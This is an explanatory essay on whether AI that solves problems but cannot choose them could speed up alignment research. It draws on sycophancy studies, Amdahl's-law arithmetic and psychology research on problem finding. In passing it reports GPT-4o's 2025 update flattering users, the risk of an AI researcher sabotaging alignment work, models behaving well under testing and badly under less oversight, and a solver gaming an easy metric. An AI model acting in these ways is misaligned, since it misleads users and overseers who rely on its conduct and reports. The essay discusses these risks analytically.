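# Can AI that solves problems but cannot choose them speed up alignment research?

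## What is research taste, and what would a solver without it look like?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its researchers train models, test them for deception and other bad behaviour, examine their internals for the causes, and argue about what would count as a trustworthy system. The field is young, and its experts disagree about which existing work is good.

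Many alignment researchers hope to hand much of their work to AI, mostly because they worry about running out of time. Once AI systems do the research that makes AI more powerful, that research could speed up sharply while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, calls this combination a recipe for disaster. He favours a remedy based on a 2022 proposal by Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI. Leike proposed building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People would then use its help to work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human. Carlsmith argues that this cannot be harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, since anyone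 able to do that could also build an aligned researcher of human level. The plan could still fail if people cannot judge the AI's research, the AI sabotages it, or time runs out.

An AI might be superb at well-posed problems, whose goals are precise enough that someone can check a proposed answer, but poor at finding such problems. How much would it help alignment research? In *24*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike told Filan (2023) that alignment work falls into two categories. The first resembles ordinary machine learning and includes implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second involves questions such as which experiments would improve human oversight of AI, or what to do after finishing a paper. Leike expected the field at large to automate the first category anyway, and thought the second contained a lot of work because alignment is "still so vague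 and confusing". Filan objected that working out what an aligned AI requires is a significant part of the difficulty. Leike agreed, but answered that an AI could add great value through small, well-scoped tasks.

### One worry, followed through a project

A research project has roughly seven stages. Someone notices a concern, poses a question about it, chooses it over other questions, designs experiments, runs them, interprets the results and decides what to do next. Real projects repeat some stages and skip others. Research on whether chatbots flatter their users, a behavior called sycophancy, has gone through all seven stages in public.

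On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically mentioned flattery, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns.

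"The chatbot flatters people" is not yet a question that an experiment can answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three published ways of making it one:

- Ask the model a mathematical or medical question. If it answers correctly, push back with a series of escalating rebuttals, and count how often it abandons the right answer.
- Have a user describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. Count how often it sides with the user.
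- Give the model requests for advice, including posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Count how often the reply protects the person's self-image, for instance by validating them or accepting their premise.

These questions can have opposite answers. As training turned SmolLM3, a small open model, from a raw text predictor into a finished chatbot, its rate of abandoned answers fell from 66% to 43%, but its agreement with users' opinions rose from 71% to 92% and its self-image score from 41% to 75%. The starting figures are rough, since raw models often ramble and the team had to discard incoherent replies, but whether training made this model more of a flatterer still depends on which question is asked.

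Selection begins once there are stated questions to choose from. A team could measure how common sycophancy is in released models, look for a way to train it out, or trace where in training it comes from. It could also work on deception instead. Earlier teams had mostly measured sycophancy or tried to reduce it. Yang and colleagues chose to look for its origin, because others had repeated the usual explanation without testing it against the earlier stages of training. No experiment could have shown beforehand that this was the best use of their time. Yet the choice matters a good deal. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgments about AI safety proposals, that some proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and that a team that starts in a poor direction can lose a lot of time.

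The design followed from how developers train chatbots. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate curated example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to produce the kind of answer people prefer when they compare two (preference training). To find out when sycophancy appears, Yang and colleagues needed a snapshot of the same model after each stage, so they picked three families of open models whose developers publish these snapshots. Running the experiment then required code, many sampled replies, and other language models to grade the replies.

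*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported, from 15,000 pairs of answers, that human preferences somewhat favour answers matching the user's beliefs, other things equal. Later papers commonly named preference training as the presumed cause of sycophancy, but Yang and colleagues found the trait largely in place before that stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also narrows the older account. It found that people prefer somewhat more validating answers on average, but often by the widest margin where agreement is appropriate. Neither result rules out the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal that OpenAI partly blamed for its 2025 update, since Yang and colleagues tested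 only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, that were trained differently from OpenAI's.

The next step is again open. Yang and colleagues also scored each training dataset by how strongly it activates an internal pattern linked to sycophancy, and the top scorers were all fine-tuning datasets. They caution that this does not establish cause. One option is to retrain a model without those datasets, which is a defined experiment. Another is to ask whether any of the three benchmarks captures what the testers felt in 2025, which would return the project to posing the problem.

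### Taste and its parts

Hardly any of these decisions followed a procedure. Research taste is the ability to make such decisions well. It means judging which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. In this broad sense, taste is used throughout a project, including to sense that an odd result deserves a second look or that an experiment will be inconclusive whatever happens.

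Narrower definitions are also common. *Research Taste*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". But taste also involves explicit reasoning, as when a researcher rejects an experiment because of a known confounder. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI-written proposals with the papers a research community went on to publish, taste covers the choice of reading, problems and methods, but not the interpretation of results.

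Taste includes three skills, and an AI could have one without the others. Problem posing means turning a vague concern into a precise question, as in the three sycophancy benchmarks. Problem selection means picking among questions already stated. Experimental taste means designing experiments and interpreting their results once the problem is chosen.

All three differ from implementation, which means writing, debugging and running code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental taste, separates that taste from implementation by using two agents. The model under test acts as a Researcher that only describes experiments and interprets reports, while a fixed Coder agent builds and runs the experiments. People have already set the problem and written the scoring code, so the benchmark does not test posing or selection. Its main measure is a compute multiplier. If a Researcher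 needs 10 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score that took the human expert 20 hours, its multiplier is two.

Skill in one part of research need not bring skill in the others, largely because some parts give much faster feedback. Researchers can often tell within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but it often takes months or years to find out that a problem was badly chosen. A human or machine that learns from outcomes therefore gets far more practice at designing experiments than at choosing problems.

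It is also much easier to score a system once the problem is fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn could grade every experiment against an actual result. To test selection, Baig and colleagues had to use the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key. Those researchers disagreed so often that the team had them discuss the proposals in pairs, then kept only strongly held judgments with a clear gap in score. Posing problems is even harder to test or train, because there is no list of candidates to rank, and a system that ranks existing questions sensibly may never think of a new one.

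People reportedly show a similar unevenness. Snieder and Larner (2014) open *Questions drive research*, a chapter for graduate students, with the physicist Zee's remark that many more theorists can answer well-posed questions than can pose the truly important ones. Zee adds that those who can pose them can usually do much of the answering too, but not the reverse. This is one physicist's impression of one field. Snieder and Larner add that answers usually follow rather directly from the right question. If that were true of alignment, even a very fast solver would save little time.

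### The hypothetical, stated exactly

The solver without taste is a hypothetical AI that solves well-posed problems at expert level or better but is weak at posing and selecting them. The name slightly overstates this weakness, because many well-posed problems require experiments, and solving those at expert level takes some experimental taste. The solver has as much of that taste as the stated goal requires, but it lacks judgment about which goals are worth stating.

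How much this weakness matters depends on what people give the solver. In the strict version they supply the question and the scoring rule, while in the loose version they supply only a research direction.

| | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| The solver receives | A precise question, a scoring rule, and limits on data and computing | A vague direction, such as "make the chatbot flatter people less" |
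| The solver returns | A method, trained model or proof that does well by the rule | Its own formulation of the problem, and a solution to that |
| People keep | Noticing, posing and selecting; checking that a good score means what they wanted; deciding what comes next | Noticing and choosing the direction; checking that the formulation fits the worry; deciding what comes next |

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built something close to the strict version. Their automated alignment researchers are AI agents that propose methods, run experiments and try again. Each agent starts from a briefing that defines one alignment failure as a specific behaviour, lists the benchmarks with the model's starting score on each, and gives the rules. The agent returns a program that trains the model, along with the resulting model. Sycophancy, one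 of the ten failures, is defined as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. People chose that definition before any agent started work. It covers the abandoned answers but not protecting someone's self-image, where there may be no fact to hold to.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, make nearly the same distinction for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. At their level F-0, people give the AI a target so specific that it only has to look for a solution, which is the strict version. At F-1, a person supplies a domain, a broad objective or a first question, and the AI proposes a reformulation or subproblem that materially changes the direction of the research. At F-2, the AI finds the question itself, with only broad guidance about the domain, and explains why it is new and significant. A close variant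 of a problem that a person supplied does not count as F-2. The loose version starts from the same input as F-1, but the AI is bad at reformulating it.

Under the strict version, the people who ask a bad question are at fault for it, whereas under the loose version the solver's weak judgment affects the product and may be hard to see there. A solver told to reduce flattery might choose to measure how often a model abandons its answers, because that is easy to grade, and then skillfully lower that rate. The SmolLM3 figures show that this rate can fall while a model increasingly sides with its users' opinions.

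Taste may not be this easy to separate from solving. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike allowed that taste might become a bottleneck, but wrote that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his team at Anthropic spends on alignment research. A reader objected in a comment that taste is not a separate activity, since even an AI writing a new codebase makes dozens of judgment calls about what to plot and which patterns to flag. If the reader is right, a solver with poor taste would make bad calls inside well-posed problems too, and the strict version would work only to the extent that the scoring rule catches them.

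Current models only partly fit this hypothetical. They will pose questions and rank proposals when asked, and they are better at some parts of taste than others. Tian and Narayanan looked at recent AI-assisted results in their field and saw AI most directly changing how problems are solved. They thought it was unclear how far AI would also influence how problems are formulated.

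## How much speed-up is possible if only the solving gets faster?

Suppose a researcher spends ten weeks on a project. Six weeks go to solving the problem, by building and running experiments or working through a proof. The other four go to posing the question, choosing it over others and deciding what the answer means for the original worry. An AI that solves ten times as fast cuts the six weeks to three working days. The project then takes 4.6 weeks, so the researcher can finish about 2.2 projects in the time one used to take. Even an AI that solved instantly would only raise that to 2.5, because the other four weeks would remain.

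This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 as a limit on how much a computer gains when only part of its work runs faster. Let p be the share of research time that goes on solving, and s the factor by which solving speeds up. If the old project took one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the solving shrinks from p to p/s. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

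S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Share of time spent solving (p) | Solving 3 times faster | Solving 10 times faster | Instant solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

Unless p is high, improving the solver beyond a factor of ten adds little. The value of p itself matters much more.

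### How researchers divide their time

Good measurements of p for alignment research do not seem to exist, and the nearest figures vary a lot. On an empirical day, one alignment researcher described in *What is it like doing AI safety work* spends about six hours coding, one hour reading and one or two talking with people, so coding alone takes up two-thirds to three-quarters of the day. On theory days, the same researcher divides the time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking, and it is hard to say how much of that is solving.

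Kwa (2026), of METR, which measures AI abilities, assumes that AI researchers in general spent half their time coding before AI helped with it. That is roughly the median guess of the people Kwa asked, and Kwa has "substantial uncertainty" about it. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI. Six stressed that planning and creating hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. These accounts fit Leike's remark that decisions of taste take up very little of his team's time. If everything except solving took 5% of the time, faster solving could make research at most 20 times as fast.

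The cap on the speed-up is lower if time spent raising money for research is counted too. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) surveyed 4,175 US professors and found that they spend on average 39% of their time on research and 9% on fundraising for it. If solving takes 60% of the research hours, it takes only 49% of the research and fundraising hours combined, and the cap falls from 2.5 to just under 2.

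It also matters when the share is measured, because p in Amdahl's law is the share before any speed-up. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down the roughly 80 hours one researcher spent on a project to generate and test exam questions with AI agents: 10% went on framing the problem and 52.5% on engineering the pipeline. But the agents were already doing much of the work. If they made the engineering faster, it would probably have taken more than 52.5% of the time without them.

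Better data on how long tasks take may take a while to arrive. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI automates each, but does not give the hours each takes. Even for ordinary jobs, Hatgis-Kessell and Aguirre's *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) describes existing estimates of each task's share of work time as coarse or produced by opaque language models. Weighting tasks by the paper's own time estimates changed 11 entries on the widely reported list of the 25 occupations most exposed to AI.

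Posing and solving are also hard to separate. Owen's interviewees move back and forth between stages, and a bug in the code can lead them to a new hypothesis about the original question, so an hour of debugging may be partly an hour of posing. Any value of p from 0.3 to 0.9 seems defensible for some kind of alignment work, which puts the cap on the speed-up anywhere from 1.4 to 10 times.

### What becomes of the freed time

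Amdahl's law already includes the gain from moving people from solving questions to posing them. For example, a team of ten might have four people who pose and choose questions, just fast enough to keep six solvers busy. If an AI takes over all the solving and the six turn out to be equally good at posing, the team answers 2.5 times as many questions, which is the cap. If the six are half as productive at posing, the gain is 1.75 times. If they cannot pose useful questions at all, each answer arrives sooner, but the team answers no more questions per year. Zee's impression is that many more physicists can answer good questions than can pose them. If that holds in alignment, most teams would fall below the cap.

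The gain can exceed the cap if extra solving makes up for a shortage of posing. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed recipe, in which every project needs the same amount of each. A researcher with a cheap solver might instead run five rough versions of an experiment and skip the week of thought about which one to run. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is zero for a fixed recipe and rises as replacement gets easier. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows that if people divide their time sensibly, Amdahl's formula gives the smallest possible gain and s itself the largest. For values in between, the gain is

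S = ((1 − p) + p·s^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the overall speed-up is 2.2 at ε = 0, 2.9 at ε = 0.5, 4.0 at ε = 1 (where the formula becomes s^p) and 6.4 at ε = 2. The cap, which is the speed-up if solving were instant, varies even more with ε. It is 2.5 at ε = 0 and 6.25 at ε = 0.5, and there is no cap from ε = 1 upwards.

Nobody knows the right value of ε for solving and choosing. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. But those values come from estimates of how capital replaces labour across whole economies, which are weak evidence about whether experiments can replace judgment. Kwa gives evidence from work closer to research. If coding took up half of work time and each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, faster coding could at most double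 code output. Yet staff at the AI company Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day. Either the extra code partly replaces other work, or much of it is of little use.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, is more pessimistic about alignment in particular. Africa argues that its main bottleneck is turning fuzzy concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, and that AI will not be able to replace human judgment there within 18 months. That implies an ε near zero for the steps that matter most. An AI that cannot choose problems can only offer faster solving in place of better choices, and this substitution may be harder than the reverse. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* allows that excellent choices of experiments can partly make up for slow coding, since a researcher who chooses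 well needs fewer experiments.

### Work that was not worth doing before

Amdahl's law also leaves out projects that nobody would have attempted before solving got faster. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people given a faster computer tend to run larger problems on it, so calculations for a fixed problem understate what they gain. The same can happen in research. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) models the production of economics papers. In its model, AI cuts the hours of assistance that a fixed study needs but can raise the total demand for assistants, because authors make their studies broader.

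The gain from speeding up only some tasks is easy to overstate. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. A document takes one hour and a code change takes five, until AI cuts the code change to one hour. The engineer's old day of work would now take 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.67. Amdahl's law gives the same figure when half the work becomes five times faster (p = 0.5, s = 5). If the engineer still splits the day equally, the new day contains more code changes and would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3. The gain in value lies between these two figures. It is 2.24 if documents and code are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them (ε) is 1.

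The time AI saves can far exceed the value it adds. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of the development of an AI system, reports that participants rated 33.2% of their tasks infeasible without AI. The time saved on those tasks is in a sense infinite, but that doesn't show what they were worth. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Cunningham suspects that much AI use is like this. A literature review that takes five minutes with a chatbot and would have taken eight hours without one seems to double the day's work, but Cunningham would not otherwise have spent the eight hours. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. These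 are self-reports from volunteers, and METR warns that such reports have been too high before.

Faster solving makes more projects feasible, but their value depends on someone being able to tell which ones are worth pursuing. The solver is bad at this, which seriously limits how much it can speed up research.

### Faster posing, slower checking

Faster solving can also shorten the time spent posing problems. A researcher who has to wait two weeks for a pilot result will think hard before starting the pilot. If the result comes back in an hour, the researcher can try a question, find that it is confused and rewrite it the same day. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* similarly argues that AI without taste can speed up research by shortening the researcher's feedback loops. If quick pilots halved the time for everything except solving, the speed-up at p = 0.6 and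 s = 10 would rise from 2.2 to 3.8, a larger improvement than instant solving alone would bring.

The effect could also go the other way. One of Owen's interviewees said that when the work is really new, writing the code and seeing all the decisions it involves is part of doing good research. A researcher who hands the coding to AI may understand the results less well and take longer to find the next question.

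Checking the AI's work adds human time. Let c be that time as a share of the original project, and add it to the denominator. With p = 0.6 and s = 10, a c of 0.1 lowers the speed-up from 2.2 to 1.8, and a c of 0.54 eliminates it. All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability worried that inspecting an unreliable AI's work could take long enough to cancel the benefit. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use AI agents, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of researchers' effort. This also follows from the arithmetic, since in the ten-week project the work that AI does not speed up grows from 40% of the total to 87%.

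Running many copies of the solver at once doesn't always save time either, because some projects depend on the results of earlier ones. Yang and colleagues had to find that sycophancy was largely in place after supervised fine-tuning before it made sense to ask which fine-tuning data might be responsible. Five ten-week projects that depend on each other in this way take 50 weeks. If the solving gets ten times faster, they take 23 weeks, and running a thousand copies of the solver would not shorten that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* draws the same distinction for companies, arguing that making every employee work several times faster is much more useful than multiplying the number of employees by the same factor.

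Computing can also slow the solver itself, since a week-long training run takes a week no matter who wrote the code. Redwood Research's rough guess is that AI research would go only about 2.15 times as fast if everyone worked four times as fast with the same computing power. Much alignment research may be less limited by computing. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores ten research areas from 1 to 10 on several factors, including how much more labour limits progress than computing does. On that factor, alignment theory gets 10, interpretability (the study of models' internals) gets 7.88, and better methods for the first stage of training get 2.12. The scores are informed guesses that combine the author's judgment with ratings by AI models.

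### What a good choice is worth

The calculation so far counts every project equally. But finishing 2.2 times as many projects is little or no improvement if they are much less useful than the ones a good researcher would have picked. For this reason, some forecasts of AI progress treat research taste as a multiplier on research output.

A simple model shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose there are n stated problems whose true values follow a bell curve. Someone estimates the value of each and picks the one that looks best. Let r be the correlation between the estimates and the true values, so that r = 1 means perfect judgment and r = 0 means guessing. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The estimate for the best-looking problem is therefore about that far above the average estimate, but part of the lead is luck,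 and only a fraction r of it carries over to the true value:

expected value above the mean = r × (expected maximum of n draws)

With 20 problems to choose from, a chooser with r = 0.8 picks one about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, while a chooser with r = 0.2 picks one only about 0.4 standard deviations better.

The benefit of choosing well depends on how much problems vary in value. If the standard deviation is as large as the average value, the good chooser's problem is worth 2.5 average problems and the poor chooser's 1.4. The good chooser then gets 1.8 times as much from each project, which is not far from the 2.2-fold speed-up that a solver ten times faster gives at p = 0.6. If the standard deviation is only a tenth of the average, the good chooser's advantage shrinks to about 11%, and the choice of problem matters little. A bell curve probably understates the importance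 of choosing if a handful of alignment problems matter far more than the rest.

No one has measured r for alignment researchers. Baig and colleagues asked experienced researchers to compare safety proposals, and they often disagreed. Two people who often disagree cannot both have an r near 1. Even if taste is valuable in principle, it may be rather scarce among humans.

### Judging afterwards instead

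If solving is fast enough, people with poor advance judgment can let the solver attempt all 20 problems and then keep the result they judge most valuable. How well this works depends on h, the correlation between the true value of the results and people's judgment after seeing them. If they always recognise the best result, they end up 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, better than the good chooser did. With h = 0.8 they get 1.5, the same as if they had had excellent taste at the start. With h = 0.2 they get 0.4, which is no better than a poor chooser gets from solving a single problem.

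Attempting more problems is a weak substitute for recognition, because the expected maximum rises only from 1.87 with 20 problems to 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. People with h = 0.4 would need the solver to attempt roughly 6,000 problems to match a chooser with r = 0.8 who picks one out of 20.

The method also replaces only problem selection. People still have to pose the 20 problems, and if each takes two weeks to state precisely, that is 40 weeks of work before the solver starts. They must then examine 20 results instead of one. Solving all 20 problems also will not reveal the most important question if it is not among them.

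Research on AI capabilities often meets the condition. A team that wants to reduce training compute can try 20 changes and keep the one that reaches the same performance with the least compute, without knowing beforehand which idea was good. A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* says that people can ultimately judge capabilities by relatively objective measures such as revenue, but alignment only by "potentially faulty human judgement". The January forecast of research areas is consistent with this, scoring the quality of feedback at 9.12 for training efficiency, 3.88 for interpretability and 1.38 for alignment theory.

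If the 20 problems are 20 precise definitions of "the chatbot flatters people", the solver returns 20 models, each with an excellent score on its own measure. The scores are not comparable, and the SmolLM3 results showed that one measure of sycophancy can improve while another gets worse. Someone has to decide which model flatters people least in the sense that matters, the judgment the team hoped to avoid. Similarly, a proof could be correct but rely on a definition of honesty that turns out to be useless.

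Sometimes real-world use settles the matter quickly, as it did with OpenAI's flattering update. But many alignment researchers worry most about models that behave well under testing and badly later, when they have more power or less oversight. For such models, the decisive evidence may come too late to use. The same comment on Carlsmith's essay points out that capabilities researchers can always recover from a failure and try again, while alignment researchers may not be able to.

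The contrast may be less stark. A reader of the forecast objected that as AI systems take on longer tasks, capabilities researchers will have to wait longer to find out how good a system is, while many areas of alignment could still work with tasks of minutes or hours. Carlsmith takes some comfort in evaluation being difficult in other fields too, so there will be a lot of commercial effort to improve it. He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. People with good reason to trust the process need not verify every result from scratch. But if the solver lacks taste, a trustworthy process would only assure them that it did the work honestly and competently, and they would still have to judge whether the question was worth asking.

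Researchers' hindsight only has to be better than their foresight. If a team's advance guesses have r = 0.2 and seeing the results raises the correlation to 0.4, its gain would rise from about 0.4 to 0.75 standard deviations. The speed-up in alignment therefore depends mainly on how much a finished answer helps people see whether the problem mattered. If it helps a lot, they can make up for the solver's inability to choose problems with more computing and checking, but if it hardly helps, they need good judgment before they start, however fast solving becomes.

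## What do studies of people show about finding and posing problems?

If people who solve problems well nearly always choose them well too, a solver that chooses them badly would be unusual and might not stay that way for long. Psychologists have looked for such a link since the 1960s, mostly in research on problem finding, which covers both noticing and posing problems. They have studied problem finding far less than problem solving. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, searched four databases for titles published from 1950 to 2015 and counted 16,848 on problem solving and 125 on problem finding.

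### Art students and a table of objects

The best-known study is in *The Creative Vision* (1976), by the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. In 1964 they brought 31 male art students in Chicago, one at a time, into a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student had an hour to choose some objects, arrange them on a table and draw them. Sawyer recounts in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that about half of the students quickly settled on an arrangement and spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others kept examining and rearranging the objects, erasing their drawings and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes.

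*The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success* (Kovar, 1983) reports that Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi scored this behaviour by how many objects a student handled, how the student explored them, and how unusual the chosen objects were. Art critics found the drawings of the more exploratory students more original and more attractive. Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museums. Those who had explored more were far more successful, and eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether.

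These scores measure how much a student explored, not the quality of the problem the student found, so a student who could not decide would also have scored well. Artists succeed partly by pleasing critics and dealers, so the follow-up may mostly show that the art world of the time liked exploratory work. Kovar adds that nobody knows whether the same students would have painted better or worse outside the artificial setting.

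The link also depended on the measure. Abdulla lists four correlations between problem finding and creativity from the team's 1971 paper, ranging from 0.13 to 0.54. With so few students, only the two highest clearly differ from zero. Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and reported a negative relationship between formulating a problem and solving it, although another correlation in their paper reached 0.65.

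### A weak link across forty studies

Abdulla combined 196 correlations from 40 studies with 6,649 participants and found an average correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). This means that differences in problem finding account for about 5% of the differences in creativity. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) is a later journal article on the same 40 studies.

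"Creativity" here includes a good deal of problem solving. Almost half of the correlations (97) came from studies that measured creativity with open-ended problem-solving tests. These averaged 0.20. Across all measures, the average was 0.16 for problem finding in science and mathematics and 0.36 for problem finding in writing.

Even these modest figures are uncertain. The individual correlations ran from −0.50 to 0.99, and nearly all of that spread comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The 0.99, from a sample of 2,636 people, looks suspiciously high, and without it the average falls to 0.196. Small studies also tended to report different results from large ones, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Still, none of this suggests that finding problems and solving them are the same skill.

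### Pupils who could solve but did not ask

Researchers in mathematics education have tested the link more directly, by asking the same pupils to pose problems and to solve them. In 1996 Silver and Cai asked more than 500 middle-school pupils to write three questions about a car journey and to solve eight open-ended problems. Cai (1998) reports in *An Investigation of U.S. and Chinese Students' Mathematical Problem Posing* that performance on the two tasks was highly correlated, and that the good solvers posed more problems and more complex ones. But many pupils found posing hard. Cai, Hwang and colleagues (2015) report in *Problem-Posing Research in Mathematics Education* that nearly 30% of what the pupils wrote was either not mathematical or not a problem, even though the instructions clearly asked for problems.

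Cai's own experiment used closely matched posing and solving tasks. In it, 181 American and 223 Chinese sixth-graders saw four figures made of dots, each slightly larger than the one before. They first wrote as many problems about the pattern as they could, and later had to draw the fifth and seventh figures. Cai divided the pupils by whether they had asked at least one question that went beyond the four given figures, such as how many dots the tenth would have.

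| | Asked beyond the given figures | Drew both new figures correctly, among those who asked | Drew both correctly, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pupils | 28% | 84% | 52% |
| Chinese pupils | 32% | 92% | 82% |

Pupils who asked the more ambitious questions were clearly better at solving problems. Cai suggests this is partly because pupils who asked about later figures may already have extended the pattern in their heads, which would have given them a head start on the drawing task.

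In the same data, solving often came without posing. Of the about 300 pupils who drew both figures correctly, almost two-thirds had never asked a question that went beyond the first four. By contrast, nearly nine in ten of the pupils who did ask such a question could also draw the figures. This fits Zee's impression of theoretical physicists. In 1975, the psychologist Patricia Arlin similarly argued that problem finding is a later stage of mental development that requires mature problem solving but does not follow automatically from it. Her theory has had mixed support. Abdulla reports that one replication found no such relationship, and the combined studies show a stronger link between problem finding and creativity in young children than in adults.

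Cai's pupils may have been able to ask better questions than they did. The instructions were to pose as many problems as possible, not ambitious ones, and pupils in both countries had little practice at this. An AI that poses dull questions might also need only better instructions.

Skill in calculation seems even less related to asking good questions. About 70% of the Chinese pupils got all four arithmetic exercises right, compared with about 30% of the Americans. The Chinese pupils also posed more problems, an average of 7.1 each compared with 4.8, but in each country only about 12% of the problems went beyond the given figures.

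Another of Cai's tasks tested whether pupils could interpret a result. They had to work out how many 36-seat buses a school needs for 1,128 people. Dividing gives 31⅓, so the school needs 32 buses unless it finds another way to seat the last 12 people. Many pupils divided correctly but did not consider what the fraction meant. The Chinese pupils calculated correctly more often than the Americans (87% to 66%) but gave an acceptable answer less often (41% to 46%).

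### Does practice at one help the other?

Teaching pupils to pose problems seems to improve their mathematics. Ran, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Engaging in Problem-Posing Interventions on Learners’ Cognitive Mathematics Outcomes*, combined 26 studies and found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class to about the 70th percentile. The gain was larger when pupils worked from example problems. But these outcomes cover mathematical learning in general. Calabrese, Capraro and Thompson (2022), in *The Relationship between Problem Posing and Problem Solving*, looked specifically for effects on problem solving in articles from 2011 to 2020 and found only seven suitable ones, with varied results.

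The opposite direction, from solving to posing, matters more for AI, since developers already have good ways to train solving and would like to know whether posing comes with it. Cai and colleagues think that pupils pose broader and more challenging problems once they have experience solving such problems. They also stress understanding, and describe a study in which elementary teachers had to invent a story problem for 1¾ ÷ ½. The Chinese teachers generally could, but the American teachers could not produce a suitable one because they did not properly understand what dividing by a fraction means. Someone who has learned only the procedure for dividing fractions can get the right answer without knowing when the calculation would be useful.

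It is hard to say how much training improves problem posing, because there is no standard test of it and no consensus on what makes a problem good. Zhang, Stylianides and Stylianides, in *Approaches to Supporting and Measuring Mathematical Problem Posing*, reviewed 39 attempts to teach it, which generally reported success. The most common criteria for judging a problem are whether it can be solved and how difficult or complex it is, but a useless research question can easily meet all of these.

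### Simon's argument that posing continues during solving

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that posing a problem and solving it are seldom separate steps in real work. His main example is an architect designing a house. The client's wishes do not settle what the house should contain or how to compare two designs. The architect starts with a few requirements, remembers others from experience, and picks a piece of the job small enough to solve, such as a rough floor plan. Working on the plan brings new requirements to mind, which change the next piece. The architect is therefore always working on a fairly well-posed problem, even though the design as a whole was never well posed.

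On this view, much of the effort that people call problem solving goes into structuring the problem. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi came to a similar conclusion about artists. Kovar explains that in their model, an artist keeps finding problems while solving them and may need to redefine the problem before finishing the work.

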